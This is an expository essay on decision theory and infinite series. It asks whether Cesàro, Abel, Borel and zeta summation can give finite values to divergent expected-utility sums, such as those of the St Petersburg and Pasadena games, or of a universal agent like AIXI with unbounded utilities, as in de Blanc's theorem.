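# Can Summation Methods Rescue Agent Objectives Built on Divergent Sums?

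## Expected utility as an infinite sum

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives its slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". Expected utility is a sum with one term for each way the world might be. The sum always exists if there are finitely many terms, but with infinitely many it may grow without limit, swing back and forth forever, or depend on the order in which the terms are added. Mathematicians have rules, called summation methods, that assign values to some series with no ordinary sum; several of them give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … the value 1/2. Whether such a rule could give an agent a usable objective depends on the kind of sum and on whether anything fixes the order of its terms.

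A hypothesis is one way the world might be (decision theorists usually say "state"). The agent gives every hypothesis a probability, and its prior is the set of probabilities it holds before seeing any evidence. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's standards. Utilities rank outcomes and also measure how far apart they are in value. Goodsell (2025) explains in *Symmetries of Value* that one outcome lies halfway between two others when getting it for sure is exactly as good as an even gamble between them.

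The contribution of a hypothesis to an option is the probability of the hypothesis times the utility the option yields if that hypothesis is true. The expected utility of the option is the sum of its contributions:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, dry weather with probability 0.7 and rain with probability 0.3. An outdoor picnic has utility 10 if it stays dry and −5 if it rains, so its contributions are 7 and −1.5 and its expected utility is 5.5. An indoor picnic has utility 4 either way, so its expected utility is 4. The outdoor picnic has the higher expected utility, so it is the better choice under the theory. Adding the contributions in either order gives the same result.

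### Four ways a series can behave

A series is an infinite list of terms in a fixed order, with plus signs between them. Its nth partial sum is the total of the first n terms. The series converges if its partial sums settle on one finite number, meaning that for any positive margin, however small, all the partial sums from some point on are within that margin of the number. That number is the sum of the series.

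A series can converge absolutely or only conditionally, and *Value without Absolute Convergence* (Lauwers and Vallentyne, 2011) illustrates both. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 + … sums to 2/3. If every term is made positive, the sum is still finite, namely 2, so the series is absolutely convergent and has the same sum in every order. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, but grows without limit if every term is made positive. It is therefore only conditionally convergent, and its sum depends on the order of its terms. For example, adding two positive terms for each negative one, (1 + 1/3 − 1/2) + (1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4) + …, gives about 1.04. By Riemann's rearrangement theorem, the terms of such a series can be ordered to give any real number as the sum.

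In the other two cases, the series does not converge. The partial sums of 1 + 1 + 1 + … eventually exceed every finite number, so the series diverges to infinity. The partial sums of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … alternate between 1 and 0, so the series oscillates.

Adding the positive and negative terms separately shows which of these cases depend on order. If both totals are finite, the series converges absolutely and has the same sum in any order. If only the positive total is infinite, the series goes to infinity in any order. If both are infinite, the sum amounts to infinity minus infinity, and the result depends on how quickly the positive terms are added relative to the negative ones. The conditionally convergent series and the oscillating series both belong to this last case.

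### Three games

Decision theorists have a coin game for each of the three troublesome cases. In each game, someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, and the payoff, in units of utility, depends on n, the number of tosses. The hypotheses are therefore the possible values of n (1, 2, 3 and so on), with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| n | Probability | St Petersburg payoff | Contribution | Pasadena payoff | Contribution | Alternating St Petersburg payoff | Contribution |
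|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | −2 | −1/2 | −4 | −1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 8/3 | 1/3 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 1 | −4 | −1/4 | −16 | −1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | 1 | 32/5 | 1/5 | 32 | 1 |

The sum for the St Petersburg game, by far the oldest of the three, diverges to infinity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli raised a version with dice in a 1713 letter, and Cramér recast it with a coin in 1728. To avoid the infinite value, Cramér proposed that the value of money rises only as its square root, which makes his game (which paid half as much as the one in the table) worth about 2.9 coins. This solution works only for prizes in money, and even then larger prizes can make up for the declining value of each extra coin. That is why modern versions state the payoffs in utility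 directly.

There is a decent argument that the game is worth more than any finite amount. Suppose the organisers call it off, with no payoff, if heads has not come up by toss 10. This shortened game has expected utility 10, and moving the cutoff to toss 1,000 raises that to 1,000. The full game is at least as good as any shortened version, since the extra tosses can only add to the player's winnings. The conclusion is still hard to accept. The player wins no more than 4 units three times in four, and every possible prize is finite, so the game would be worth more than any prize it offers.

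*Vexing expectations* (Nover and Hájek, 2004) introduced the Pasadena game, which pays 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and costs the player 2ⁿ/n when n is even. Its contributions form the conditionally convergent series above, whose partial sums run 1, 0.5, 0.83, 0.58, 0.78 and approach 0.69. Cutting the game short no longer gives a lower bound on its value, as it did for St Petersburg, because the omitted tosses contain both unlimited gains and unlimited losses.

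Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations In Order*, added the alternating St Petersburg game, which has the payoffs of the original with every second one turned into a loss. Its contributions are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, the oscillating series. Even in the order of the tosses they have no sum. (Goodsell uses the same game with the signs reversed, so that the partial sums move between −1 and 0.)

All three games require unbounded utilities. If every utility had an absolute value of at most some number B, the absolute values of the contributions would add up to at most B, because the probabilities add up to 1. The sum would then converge absolutely whatever the hypotheses were.

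### Why the standard theory refuses a value

*The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, by Sprenger and Heesen, gives the textbook definition of expectation for games of this kind. Under this definition, a game has an expectation only if the sum of its contributions converges absolutely, meaning that their absolute values have a finite total. The Pasadena game therefore has no expectation, even though its series converges when the terms are added in the order of the tosses.

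The definition is strict because a game is a set of payoffs with probabilities attached, and a set has no order. Sprenger and Heesen, for example, number the outcomes of the Pasadena game with all the integers, putting the losses on the left of their table, the gains on the right and the payoff of 2 in the middle. The table describes the same game but has no first entry from which to start adding. If a conditionally convergent sum counted as an expectation, two people who agreed on every probability and payoff could calculate different expectations for the same game because they listed its outcomes in different orders.

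Decision theorists use similar definitions. Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, first leaves expected utility undefined unless the contributions converge to the same real number in every order, which excludes all three games. He then allows infinity as a value, as a number of authors do. The St Petersburg game then has infinite expected utility, because its sum goes to infinity in every order. The other two games still have no value.

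This is mathematically sound. Nover and Hájek object that a theory of choice should guide decisions, and that this one "goes silent when we want it to speak". Someone offered the Pasadena game has to accept or decline, and the terms of the offer are precise. To show that the sum need not follow the order of the tosses, they imagine a stack of cards, each stating one possible outcome and its payoff. If somebody drops the cards and stacks them again in a different order, the game is unchanged, since each card still states the same condition and payoff. Yet anyone who adds up the cards' contributions to the expected utility from the top of the new stack may get a different total.

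They add a second game, Altadena, which pays exactly one unit more than Pasadena for every outcome of the tosses: 3, −1, 11/3, −3, 37/5 and so on. Altadena is clearly the better choice, but expected utility theory cannot rank it above Pasadena because neither game has an expected utility. Summed in the order of the tosses, Altadena's contributions converge to about 1.69, but again only conditionally. Meacham's statement of the standard rule permits any option that no other option beats, so it permits both games. Sprenger and Heesen report a result by Fine that the usual axioms of expected utility theory are even compatible with preferring Pasadena to Altadena.

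Baker argues instead that decision theory gives many conflicting answers about the Pasadena game, one for each order of summation, and that it is right to be sensitive to order. He thinks the properly paradoxical case is the alternating St Petersburg game, where the theory gives no answer even after the order is restricted. Part of this disagreement is about what to call standard decision theory. Pasadena has no expectation if expectation requires absolute convergence, but too many if an expectation is whatever the series adds up to in some order. The two games still differ, because someone who could justify adding in the order of the tosses would have a value for Pasadena but would need something more, such as a summation method, for the alternating game.

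Another response is to dismiss the games as fantasies. Jeffrey said that anyone offering the St Petersburg game must be lying, because no bank could cover the prizes. But such a game can spoil an agent's calculations even if the agent doubts the offer. Take an option that yields 10 units with probability 0.99 and a Pasadena game with probability 0.01. The terms of its expected utility are 9.9, then 0.01, −0.005, 0.0033 and so on. Multiplying the Pasadena terms by 0.01, or by any other probability above zero, does not make their sum absolutely convergent, so the whole option has no expected utility either.

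Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, takes this possibility seriously as a problem for ethics. If there is some chance that somebody will one day play a Pasadena game for moral stakes, then the total value of the future has no expectation, and expected value theory cannot rank any real option above another, or even as equal to itself. Wilkinson grants that we might know nobody will ever play such a game, and so could give it probability zero. He puts more weight on a model of life spreading through space, which leads to the same problem without anyone playing a Pasadena game.

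Nover and Hájek had already considered and rejected proposals to restrict decision theory to finitely many hypotheses or to bounded utilities. In a later paper, *Perplexing expectations* (2006), they suggested that further axioms about preference might determine what the Pasadena game is worth. A summation method would be one candidate for such an addition to the theory.

### Sums over hypotheses and sums over time

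An agent that acts over a long period has a second sum to deal with. Under any one hypothesis it may receive a reward at every time step, and it must add these up before it can say how good that hypothesis would be. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to cope with any computable environment, has both sums in its objective. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) it maximises its expected total future reward across all the environments consistent with what it has perceived so far. It weighs every environment by its prior probability, as *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) sets out. Leaving aside chance events within an environment, one can write the objective as

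EU = Σᵢ pᵢ (γ₁rᵢ₁ + γ₂rᵢ₂ + γ₃rᵢ₃ + …)

where pᵢ is the probability of hypothesis i, rᵢₜ is the reward at time t if that hypothesis is true, and γₜ is a discount factor, which usually shrinks as t grows. The sum in brackets runs over time. The outer sum runs over hypotheses.

Either sum can diverge on its own. If an agent is certain of its environment, does not discount and receives a reward of 1 at every step, the sum inside the brackets is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which diverges. In the St Petersburg game, each hypothesis brings a single payment, so the sum inside the brackets has only one term, but the outer sum diverges. If rewards stay between 0 and 1 and the discount factors add up to 1, both sums converge, because no bracket can exceed 1 and so neither can their weighted average.

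The two sums also differ in whether they come with an order. Lauwers and Vallentyne point out that times are ordered. They consider an endless life whose daily values are 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1 and so on. Added in that order, the total climbs to infinity. If the same values are rearranged as 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, −1 and so on, the total falls to minus infinity. They argue that only the first calculation bears on how good the life is, because nobody can live through the second day and the fourth without living through the third. They stress that this is a claim about value. No theorem establishes it, but it does rest on something in the world other than the way the problem is written down.

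Exactly one hypothesis is true, so hypotheses do not follow one another in this way. One can list them by toss number, by probability or by the length of a program that describes them, but the agent does not experience them in turn. Lauwers and Vallentyne allow that the Pasadena payoffs have an order in time if the coin is tossed once a day and any payoff comes a second later, in which case they value the game at 0.69. That order disappears if all the tosses fall within an hour and any payoff comes an hour after that. Even in the daily version, though, the player receives only one payment, so the dates order rival hypotheses rather than a sequence of payments.

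Discounting can make the sum over time converge without making the sum over hypotheses converge. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the discounted total of rewards is only one example of a utility function, and an agent may have a more general one that assigns a number to a whole history at once. The inner sum in brackets then disappears, leaving only the outer sum over hypotheses. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that this outer sum is undefined for a broad class of unbounded utility functions when the hypotheses include every computable environment that fits the evidence.

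## Why a universal agent's expected utility diverges

A universal agent such as AIXI needs a prior over every computable environment. The standard choice is the universal prior, which gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. If the agent's utilities are unbounded and computable, its expected-utility sum diverges, and the terms are far larger than those of the three coin games.

### The universal prior and AIXI

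*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) uses coin tosses to explain the prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Suppose someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit and runs it on a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. A given program of ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ, the probability that the tosses produce it, which is 1/1,024 for 10 bits and about one in a million for 20 bits. The prior probability of a string of data is the probability that the machine's output begins with that string, so it is high for strings that some short program can produce. Solomonoff proved that predictions based on this prior converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. After the first few binary digits of π, for example, the prior gives a high probability to the correct next digit.

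AIXI applies the same weights to environments. Each environment is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns perceptions, including rewards. At every step, AIXI finds the plan with the highest expected total reward under the programs that fit its perceptions so far, and takes that plan's first action. No other agent has a higher expected total reward under these weights, though AIXI does not earn the highest possible reward in every environment, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out. No computer could carry out this calculation, so AIXI is a standard of comparison rather than a design.

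All this requires the expected reward to exist. Hutter guarantees this by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and some fixed maximum and that the agent acts for a finite number of steps, so the total is bounded. *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replaces the rewards with a utility function and assumes it is bounded, because otherwise the sum might not converge.

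*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gets a bound on utility less directly. It allows any continuous utility function, which means that all histories sharing a long enough beginning with a given history must have nearly the same utility as that history. It also allows only finitely many actions and perceptions at each step. Suppose utilities had no upper limit. Then there would be some first step for which the histories beginning with it still had no upper limit on utility, then some second step for which the same was true, and so on. Together these steps form a single infinite history with a finite utility, yet histories that agree with it for arbitrarily long have arbitrarily large utilities. That contradicts continuity, so the utilities must be bounded.

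Without a bound on utility, the sum can easily diverge. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* describes an agent whose utility rises in proportion to the number of happy lives. One of the agent's hypotheses is a program that replays everything the agent has observed so far, computes m↑↑↑m for some number m, and then simulates a long happy life that many times. For m = 2 this is only 4, but for m = 3 it is a tower of powers, 3^3^3^…, containing more than seven trillion 3s. A larger m lengthens the program only by the few bits needed to write m down. The draft therefore sets the program's weight at a constant divided by m, which shrinks far more slowly than the number of lives grows.

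That weight cannot be quite right, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite and probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The program also needs extra bits to mark where the number m ends. Hutter gives a bound showing that the weight is then at least a constant divided by m(log m)². The number of lives still grows faster than these weights shrink, so the contributions still grow without limit.

### What de Blanc assumes

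The happy-lives argument depends on a particular prior and kind of utility function, but de Blanc's theorems cover many more of both. In de Blanc's 2007 model, an environment is a function that takes one natural number (the agent's action) and returns another (what the agent observes). The agent has already tried finitely many inputs and knows their results, so it can work out the utility of repeating one of them. The theorem concerns the inputs it has not tried. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the model to an agent that acts repeatedly. The environment takes all the agent's actions so far and returns the next perception, and the agent compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action after any history.

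The 2009 theorem needs four assumptions. The first, which makes the agent universal, is that it assigns a positive probability to every computable environment. The agent may have other hypotheses too, including uncomputable ones.

It also needs a computable lower bound on these probabilities. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. There must be a positive function ρ, which a program can calculate, such that if program i describes an environment, that environment has a probability of at least ρ(i). If program i doesn't describe an environment, perhaps because it runs forever without responding, ρ(i) can be any positive number. The prior itself need not be computable, and the universal prior is not, because no general method finds the shortest program for an environment. But the universal prior does have a computable lower bound, because any program for an environment is at least as long as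 the shortest one, so its length gives a lower bound on the environment's weight.

The third assumption is that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper, and likens it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends rather than the family and friends themselves.

Finally, utility must be computably unbounded. A program must be able to read the beginning of a sequence of perceptions and, at least sometimes, output a lower bound on utility that holds however the sequence continues, and there must be no limit to how large these bounds can be. Suppose that at each step a bell either rings or is silent, and that utility is the number of rings before the first silence, or 0 if the silence never comes. A program can count the rings once the bell falls silent, so this utility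 function is computably unbounded. (It is not continuous, because utility grows with the number of rings before the first silence but is 0 if the ringing never stops.) The theorem applies to this agent as long as the bell has rung at every step so far, since its utility is fixed after the first silence. Any unbounded utility function that a program can calculate also meets the condition.

### The proof

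The simplest version of the proof is for the 2007 model, where de Blanc requires the absolute value of utility to be at least as large as that of some unbounded computable function. The proof starts with a function B that grows too fast for any program to compute. When programs 1 to j all run on the same input, some may never stop, and B(j) is the largest number that any of the others outputs. B is related to the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

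B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Suppose instead that for some computable function f, B(j) is greater than f(j) for only finitely many j. Adding a large enough constant to f then gives a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number, so some program, say number p, outputs F(p). But B(p) is the largest output among programs 1 to p, so B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts F being greater than B everywhere.

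The proof next builds an environment from each program n. For every input the agent has already tried, the environment returns the recorded result, so it fits all the data. Given a new input, it runs program n, then searches for an observation whose utility is at least as large as the program's output in absolute value, and returns that observation. The search always succeeds because utility is unbounded. If program n never stops, the environment never responds and so is not a hypothesis, but the proof uses only programs that do stop. Let G(n) be the number of the program that describes this environment. G is computable because that program can be written mechanically from n.

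It remains to compare the utilities with the probabilities. The environment built from program n has a probability of at least ρ(G(n)). Let q(j) be the largest of the numbers 1/ρ(G(1)), 1/ρ(G(2)), …, 1/ρ(G(j)). A program can compute q, so B(j) is greater than q(j) for infinitely many j. For any such j, let u be the number of the program, among the first j, that outputs B(j). The environment built from it satisfies

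|probability × utility| ≥ ρ(G(u)) × B(j) ≥ B(j)/q(j) > 1.

B(j) grows without limit and each environment has only one utility, so these must be infinitely many different hypotheses. Their terms do not shrink towards zero, as the terms of a convergent series must, so the series has no finite sum in any order. Each environment runs one program, and infinitely many of those programs have large enough outputs, so no environment has to compute B, which would be impossible.

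The 2009 proof has the same structure. The agent now conditions on its history, but this does not lower the probability of any environment that was certain to produce that history, so the lower bound on probability still holds. The environments in this version also ignore the agent's actions and produce the same perceptions under every policy, so the large contributions appear in every policy's expected utility.

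De Blanc concludes that every policy's expected utility is either plus infinity or undefined if utility is computably unbounded above, and either minus infinity or undefined if utility is computably unbounded below. If utility is computably unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is undefined, because the positive and negative contributions both have infinite totals.

Putting a lower limit on utility does not help much. The negative contributions then have a finite total, so every policy has an expected utility of plus infinity, and an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer one to another. This is the St Petersburg problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* says that if utility is computable and unbounded, the universal prior has to assign a reasonable probability to a St Petersburg game. Discounting does not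 help either if a single reward can be arbitrarily large, because some environments give rewards large enough to offset any discount.

### How large the contributions become

The theorem needs only contributions of size 1, which is the size of every contribution in the St Petersburg game. A small change to the proof shows that they become much larger. Choose any computable function g that never decreases, such as g(i) = 2^i, and replace q(j) with the largest of the numbers

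g(G(n))/ρ(G(n)), for n = 1, 2, …, j.

This function is also computable, so B(j) exceeds it for infinitely many j. As before, let u be the program among the first j that outputs B(j). The environment built from u has utility greater than g(G(u))/ρ(G(u)) and probability at least ρ(G(u)), so its contribution is greater than g(G(u)) in absolute value.

We can list the hypotheses by program number, entering each environment at the first program that describes it. This environment comes no later than position G(u), so its contribution is larger than g evaluated at its position. The same is true of infinitely many other hypotheses, so the contributions exceed 2^i at infinitely many positions i, and they also exceed any faster-growing computable function infinitely often. Cesàro and Abel summation can both handle 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, but not a series whose terms grow this fast.

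### An attempted counterexample

In 2011 a LessWrong post, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, tried to show that an unbounded utility function could have a finite expected utility. It numbers the hypotheses from 1 and gives the i-th a probability of 3/4^i, so the probabilities add up to 1. Under the i-th hypothesis, no action has a utility above 2^i. The i-th hypothesis therefore contributes at most 3/2^i, and the expected utility of any action is at most 3.

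The arithmetic is correct, but the post chose its own list of hypotheses, while the theorem requires the agent to give a positive probability to every computable function that fits its data. One commenter described a function missing from the list. It matches the fourth function on every input the agent has tried and differs from it on all the others, so it is computable and fits the data exactly as well. The post's author conceded. The counterexample would work for an agent that could give such hypotheses a probability of zero, but the agent would have to rule them out without evidence. An example from the thread is the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold on every day except one.

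Another proposal in the thread was to fit the prior to the utilities. If the n-th hypothesis has a probability proportional to 1/2^n divided by its utility, the contributions shrink and the sum converges. This does not contradict the theorem either, because such a prior has no computable lower bound. Calculating the bound for program n requires knowing the utility it leads to, and if the program never stops, the calculation never ends. One commenter therefore thought it easy to oversell de Blanc's result, which depends on having a lower bound for every program number, even when nobody knows whether the program describes an environment. The proof does depend on this, but the universal prior has such a bound, so the point helps only an agent with some other prior.

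### Whether differences between actions diverge too

An agent can choose between two actions if it knows only the expected difference in their utilities, and the terms that make each expected utility diverge might cancel in that difference. The terms in the 2009 proof do cancel, because they come from environments that ignore what the agent does and so add the same amount to both actions.

The universal prior also includes environments that do respond to the agent's choice. Hutter describes a pair of them in which the first action determines every reward. In one, action 1 brings a reward of 1 at every step and action 0 brings no reward. In the other, the two actions are swapped. Similar pairs with much higher stakes show that the difference diverges as well.

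Suppose the agent must now press a left or right button, and its utility is computably unbounded above. Let c be the utility of everything it has perceived so far followed by blank perceptions forever. For each program n, there is an environment that first replays the agent's past perceptions. If the agent then presses right, the environment shows blank perceptions forever. If the agent presses left, the environment runs program n, searches for a sequence of perceptions whose utility is at least c plus the program's output, and shows that sequence. In this environment, pressing left is better than pressing right by at least the output of program n, whatever the agent does afterwards.

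These environments are computable, so their probabilities have a computable lower bound, and the rest of de Blanc's proof still applies. Infinitely many terms in the expected difference are therefore at least 1. Swapping the two buttons gives another family of environments, in which pressing right is better, and infinitely many of these contribute −1 or less. The expected difference is therefore infinity minus infinity, and no order of summation gives it a finite value. This is true even if utility is bounded below, in which case each button has an expected utility of plus infinity but the difference between them is undefined.

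The difference between two options can have an expected value even when neither option does. For example, the Altadena game is worth one unit more than the Pasadena game because it pays one unit more in every outcome. But this depends on the two payoffs being linked under every hypothesis. An agent with the universal prior cannot count on such a link between the payoffs of two different actions, because some computable environment that fits everything it has seen breaks the link, and the prior gives that environment a positive probability.

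## What Cesàro, Abel and related methods can sum

An agent whose contributions have no ordinary sum could use another rule to turn them into a single number. Euler and others used divergent series freely in the eighteenth century, but in the 1820s the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel called them "the invention of the devil". Cais's *Divergent Series* attributes part of this hostility to the lack of any definition of such a sum. Ernesto Cesàro gave an explicit definition in 1890, and other mathematicians soon proposed more. Each summation method is a definition of this kind, so the question for an agent is whether the method's values would lead to sensible preferences, not whether they are the true ones.

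### Cesàro summation

Cesàro summation assigns a series the limit of the running averages of its partial sums, when that limit exists. The partial sums of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and their running averages are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, … The average of the first n partial sums is 1/2 if n is even and 1/2 + 1/(2n) if n is odd, so the Cesàro sum is 1/2.

If a series converges, its Cesàro sum equals its ordinary sum. From some point on, all its partial sums lie close to the ordinary sum, and the earlier ones make up a smaller and smaller share of the average.

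The method can also be described by the weight it puts on each term. The average of the first n partial sums is

a₁ + (1 − 1/n)a₂ + (1 − 2/n)a₃ + … + (1/n)aₙ

because a₁ appears in all n partial sums, a₂ in all but one, and aₙ only in the last. An ordinary partial sum counts the first n terms in full and leaves out the rest, whereas the Cesàro average phases the terms out gradually. As n grows, the weight on any particular term rises to 1.

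The partial sums of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … swing too widely for one round of averaging to give a limit. They are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on, and their averages are 1, 0, 2/3, 0, 3/5, 0 and so on. Every second average is 0, while the others approach 1/2. Averaging the averages gives 1, 0.5, 0.56, 0.42, 0.45, 0.38 and so on, which slowly approaches 1/4. Cais defines the Cesàro sum of order k as the limit after k rounds of averaging, so this series has a sum of order 2 but none of order 1. Repeated averaging is due to Otto Hölder. Cesàro used a formula for the weights instead, but the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Cesàro summation methods* states that the two methods are equivalent.

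### Abel summation

Abel summation gives later terms less weight by multiplying the nth term by xⁿ, where x is between 0 and 1. If the weighted series converges for every such x, and its sum approaches a limit as x rises to 1, that limit is the Abel sum. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Abel summation method* traces the technique to Leibniz and Euler. The method is named after Abel because of his theorem on power series, which implies that a convergent series' Abel sum equals its ordinary sum.

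For 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, the weighted series is

S = x − x² + x³ − x⁴ + …

Multiplying S = x − x² + x³ − … by x gives xS = x² − x³ + x⁴ − …. Adding the two series leaves S + xS = x, so S = x/(1 + x). This is 0.474 at x = 0.9 and 0.497 at x = 0.99, and it approaches 1/2 as x approaches 1.

The same trick works for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …. If T = x − 2x² + 3x³ − …, then T + xT = x − x² + x³ − …, which is the S just calculated. So T = x/(1 + x)², and the Abel sum is 1/4.

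An agent that discounts future rewards by a constant factor uses the same weights x, x², x³ and so on. Abel summation over hypotheses applies them to positions in a list rather than to times, then takes the limit of the weighted sum as x rises to 1.

### Euler, Borel and zeta methods

Neither Cesàro nor Abel summation can sum 1 − 2 + 4 − 8 + …. At x = 0.6, the terms weighted by xⁿ grow in size like 1.2ⁿ, so the weighted series diverges and there is no Abel sum. For 0 ≤ x < 1/2, the weighted series sums to 1/(1 + 2x). This formula equals 1/3 at x = 1, but MathWorld's *Abel RegularizedSum* points out that this value is not an Abel sum.

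Euler's method reaches 1/3 by repeatedly averaging neighbouring partial sums. The partial sums are 1, −1, 3, −5, 11 and so on. Averaging each with the next gives a second row that starts 0, 1, −1, 3, and averaging neighbours in that row gives a third, which starts with 0.5. The first numbers in successive rows are 1, 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and so on, which converge to 1/3.

Borel summation can deal with still faster growth. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Borel summation method* gives two versions, one of which is the integral

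∫₀^∞ e^(−u) (a₀ + a₁u + a₂u²/2! + a₃u³/3! + …) du

Borel summation multiplies the nth term by uⁿ/n!, which makes the series much more likely to converge. It then multiplies the sum by e^(−u) and integrates from u = 0 to ∞, which undoes the division by n! because the integral of e^(−u)uⁿ is n!. For 1 − 2 + 4 − 8 + …, the new series sums to e^(−2u), so the method integrates e^(−3u) and again gives 1/3.

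Even this method does not directly sum 0! − 1! + 2! − 3! + …, because the bracket is 1 − u + u² − u³ + …, which converges only for u below 1. Mathematicians often extend the method by using 1/(1 + u) for larger u as well, which gives a sum of about 0.596.

Zeta methods divide the nth term by nˢ, with s large enough for the series to converge, and then extend the formula for the sum to s = 0. They give 1 + 1 + 1 + … the value −1/2 and 1 + 2 + 3 + … the value −1/12. Physicists use such values, but an agent could hardly use them to rank gambles, as the series of pure gains below show.

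### Which methods are stronger

One method is stronger than another if it sums every series the other does, to the same value, and also sums some that the other can't. Each order of Cesàro summation is stronger than the one before, and Abel summation is stronger than all of them. For example, 1 − 3 + 6 − 10 + … requires Cesàro summation of order 3, which gives 1/8. The power series for e^(1/(1+x)) at x = 1 has terms that grow too fast for Cesàro summation of any order, but Abel summation gives √e, about 1.65.

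| Series | Ordinary sum | Cesàro, order 1 | Cesàro, order 2 | Abel | Borel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … | none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … | none | none | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 − 2 + 4 − 8 + … | none | none | none | none | 1/3 |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + … | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Summation methods* distinguishes Abelian from Tauberian theorems. An Abelian theorem describes what the behaviour of the partial sums implies about their averages. For example, if the partial sums converge, the averages converge to the same number. A Tauberian theorem is a converse that needs an extra condition, because averages can converge when partial sums do not. In 1897, Alfred Tauber proved the original one, that a series with an Abel sum converges in the ordinary sense if n times its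 nth term goes to zero. J. E. Littlewood later showed that it is enough for this product to stay bounded.

Littlewood's theorem limits which divergent sums these methods can handle. If the nth term of an agent's sum is never larger than some constant divided by n, then the sum either converges or has no Abel sum, and hence no Cesàro sum of any order.

### What the properties mean for preferences

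A summation method is regular if it gives every convergent series its ordinary sum. An agent that adopts a regular method therefore keeps every expected utility it already had, as long as it adds the contributions in the same order. For example, the outdoor picnic is still worth 5.5 and the indoor one 4.

A method is linear if multiplying every term by a constant multiplies the value by that constant, and adding two series term by term adds their values. With a linear method, changing the unit of utility doesn't change the agent's ranking of options. If a separate coin toss decides which of two options the agent gets, the value of this lottery is halfway between theirs. Opposite bets also cancel, so if a game is worth 1/2, taking the other side is worth −1/2.

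A method is stable if removing the first term of a series lowers the value by that term. With a stable method, an agent can put an impossible hypothesis, which contributes zero, at the top of its list without changing any values. It can also reorder any finite number of hypotheses, because it can take them off the top one at a time and put them back in another order. Moving infinitely many hypotheses can change the value. Cesàro and Abel summation are both regular, linear and stable. Borel summation is regular and linear but not always stable, so a series that has a Borel sum may lose it when its terms are shifted by one place.

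Linearity and stability often fix the value of a series. If 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … has a finite value s, then stability gives s = 1 + (−1 + 1 − 1 + …), and linearity makes the part in brackets equal to −s. So s = 1 − s, and s must be 1/2. Similarly, let t be the finite value of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …. By stability, 0 + 1 − 2 + 3 − … also has the value t, and adding the two series term by term gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. So 2t = 1/2, and t must be 1/4. An agent that requires linearity and stability will therefore get the same values from any method that sums these series.

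The last property, monotonicity, is the closest to ordinary ideas about rational choice. A method is monotone if raising some terms and lowering none never lowers the value. So an agent using it never ranks an option below another that is no better under any hypothesis. Cesàro and Abel summation are monotone because they put no negative weight on any term. For two options with finite values, they also satisfy the stricter rule that an option ranks higher if it is better under some hypothesis with positive probability and no worse under the others. Subtracting the worse option's series from the better one's leaves no negative terms and at least one positive term d. By monotonicity, the resulting series is worth at least as much as one containing only d and zeros, whose value is d by regularity.

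### Series of gains alone

The expected payoff of the St Petersburg game is the series 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which no stable method can give a finite value s. Removing the first 1 leaves the same series, so s would have to equal s − 1. The zeta method can assign the value −1/2 only because it is not stable. An agent that used this value would pay to avoid a game in which it cannot lose money.

A similar argument shows that no method that is both linear and stable can give 1 + 2 + 3 + … a finite value. Under a stable method, putting a zero in front of the series does not change its sum, and subtracting 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + … from the original leaves 1 + 1 + 1 + … again. Cais gets −1/12 with algebra that inserts zeros between the terms of 2 + 4 + 6 + …, which linearity and stability do not permit. Natiello and Solari, in *On the Removal of Infinities from Divergent Series*, reach a similar conclusion about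 some of the series that physicists meet in renormalisation, a technique for removing infinities from calculations. Giving those series finite values leads to contradictions under a minimal set of rules for sums, which they call Hardy's axioms.

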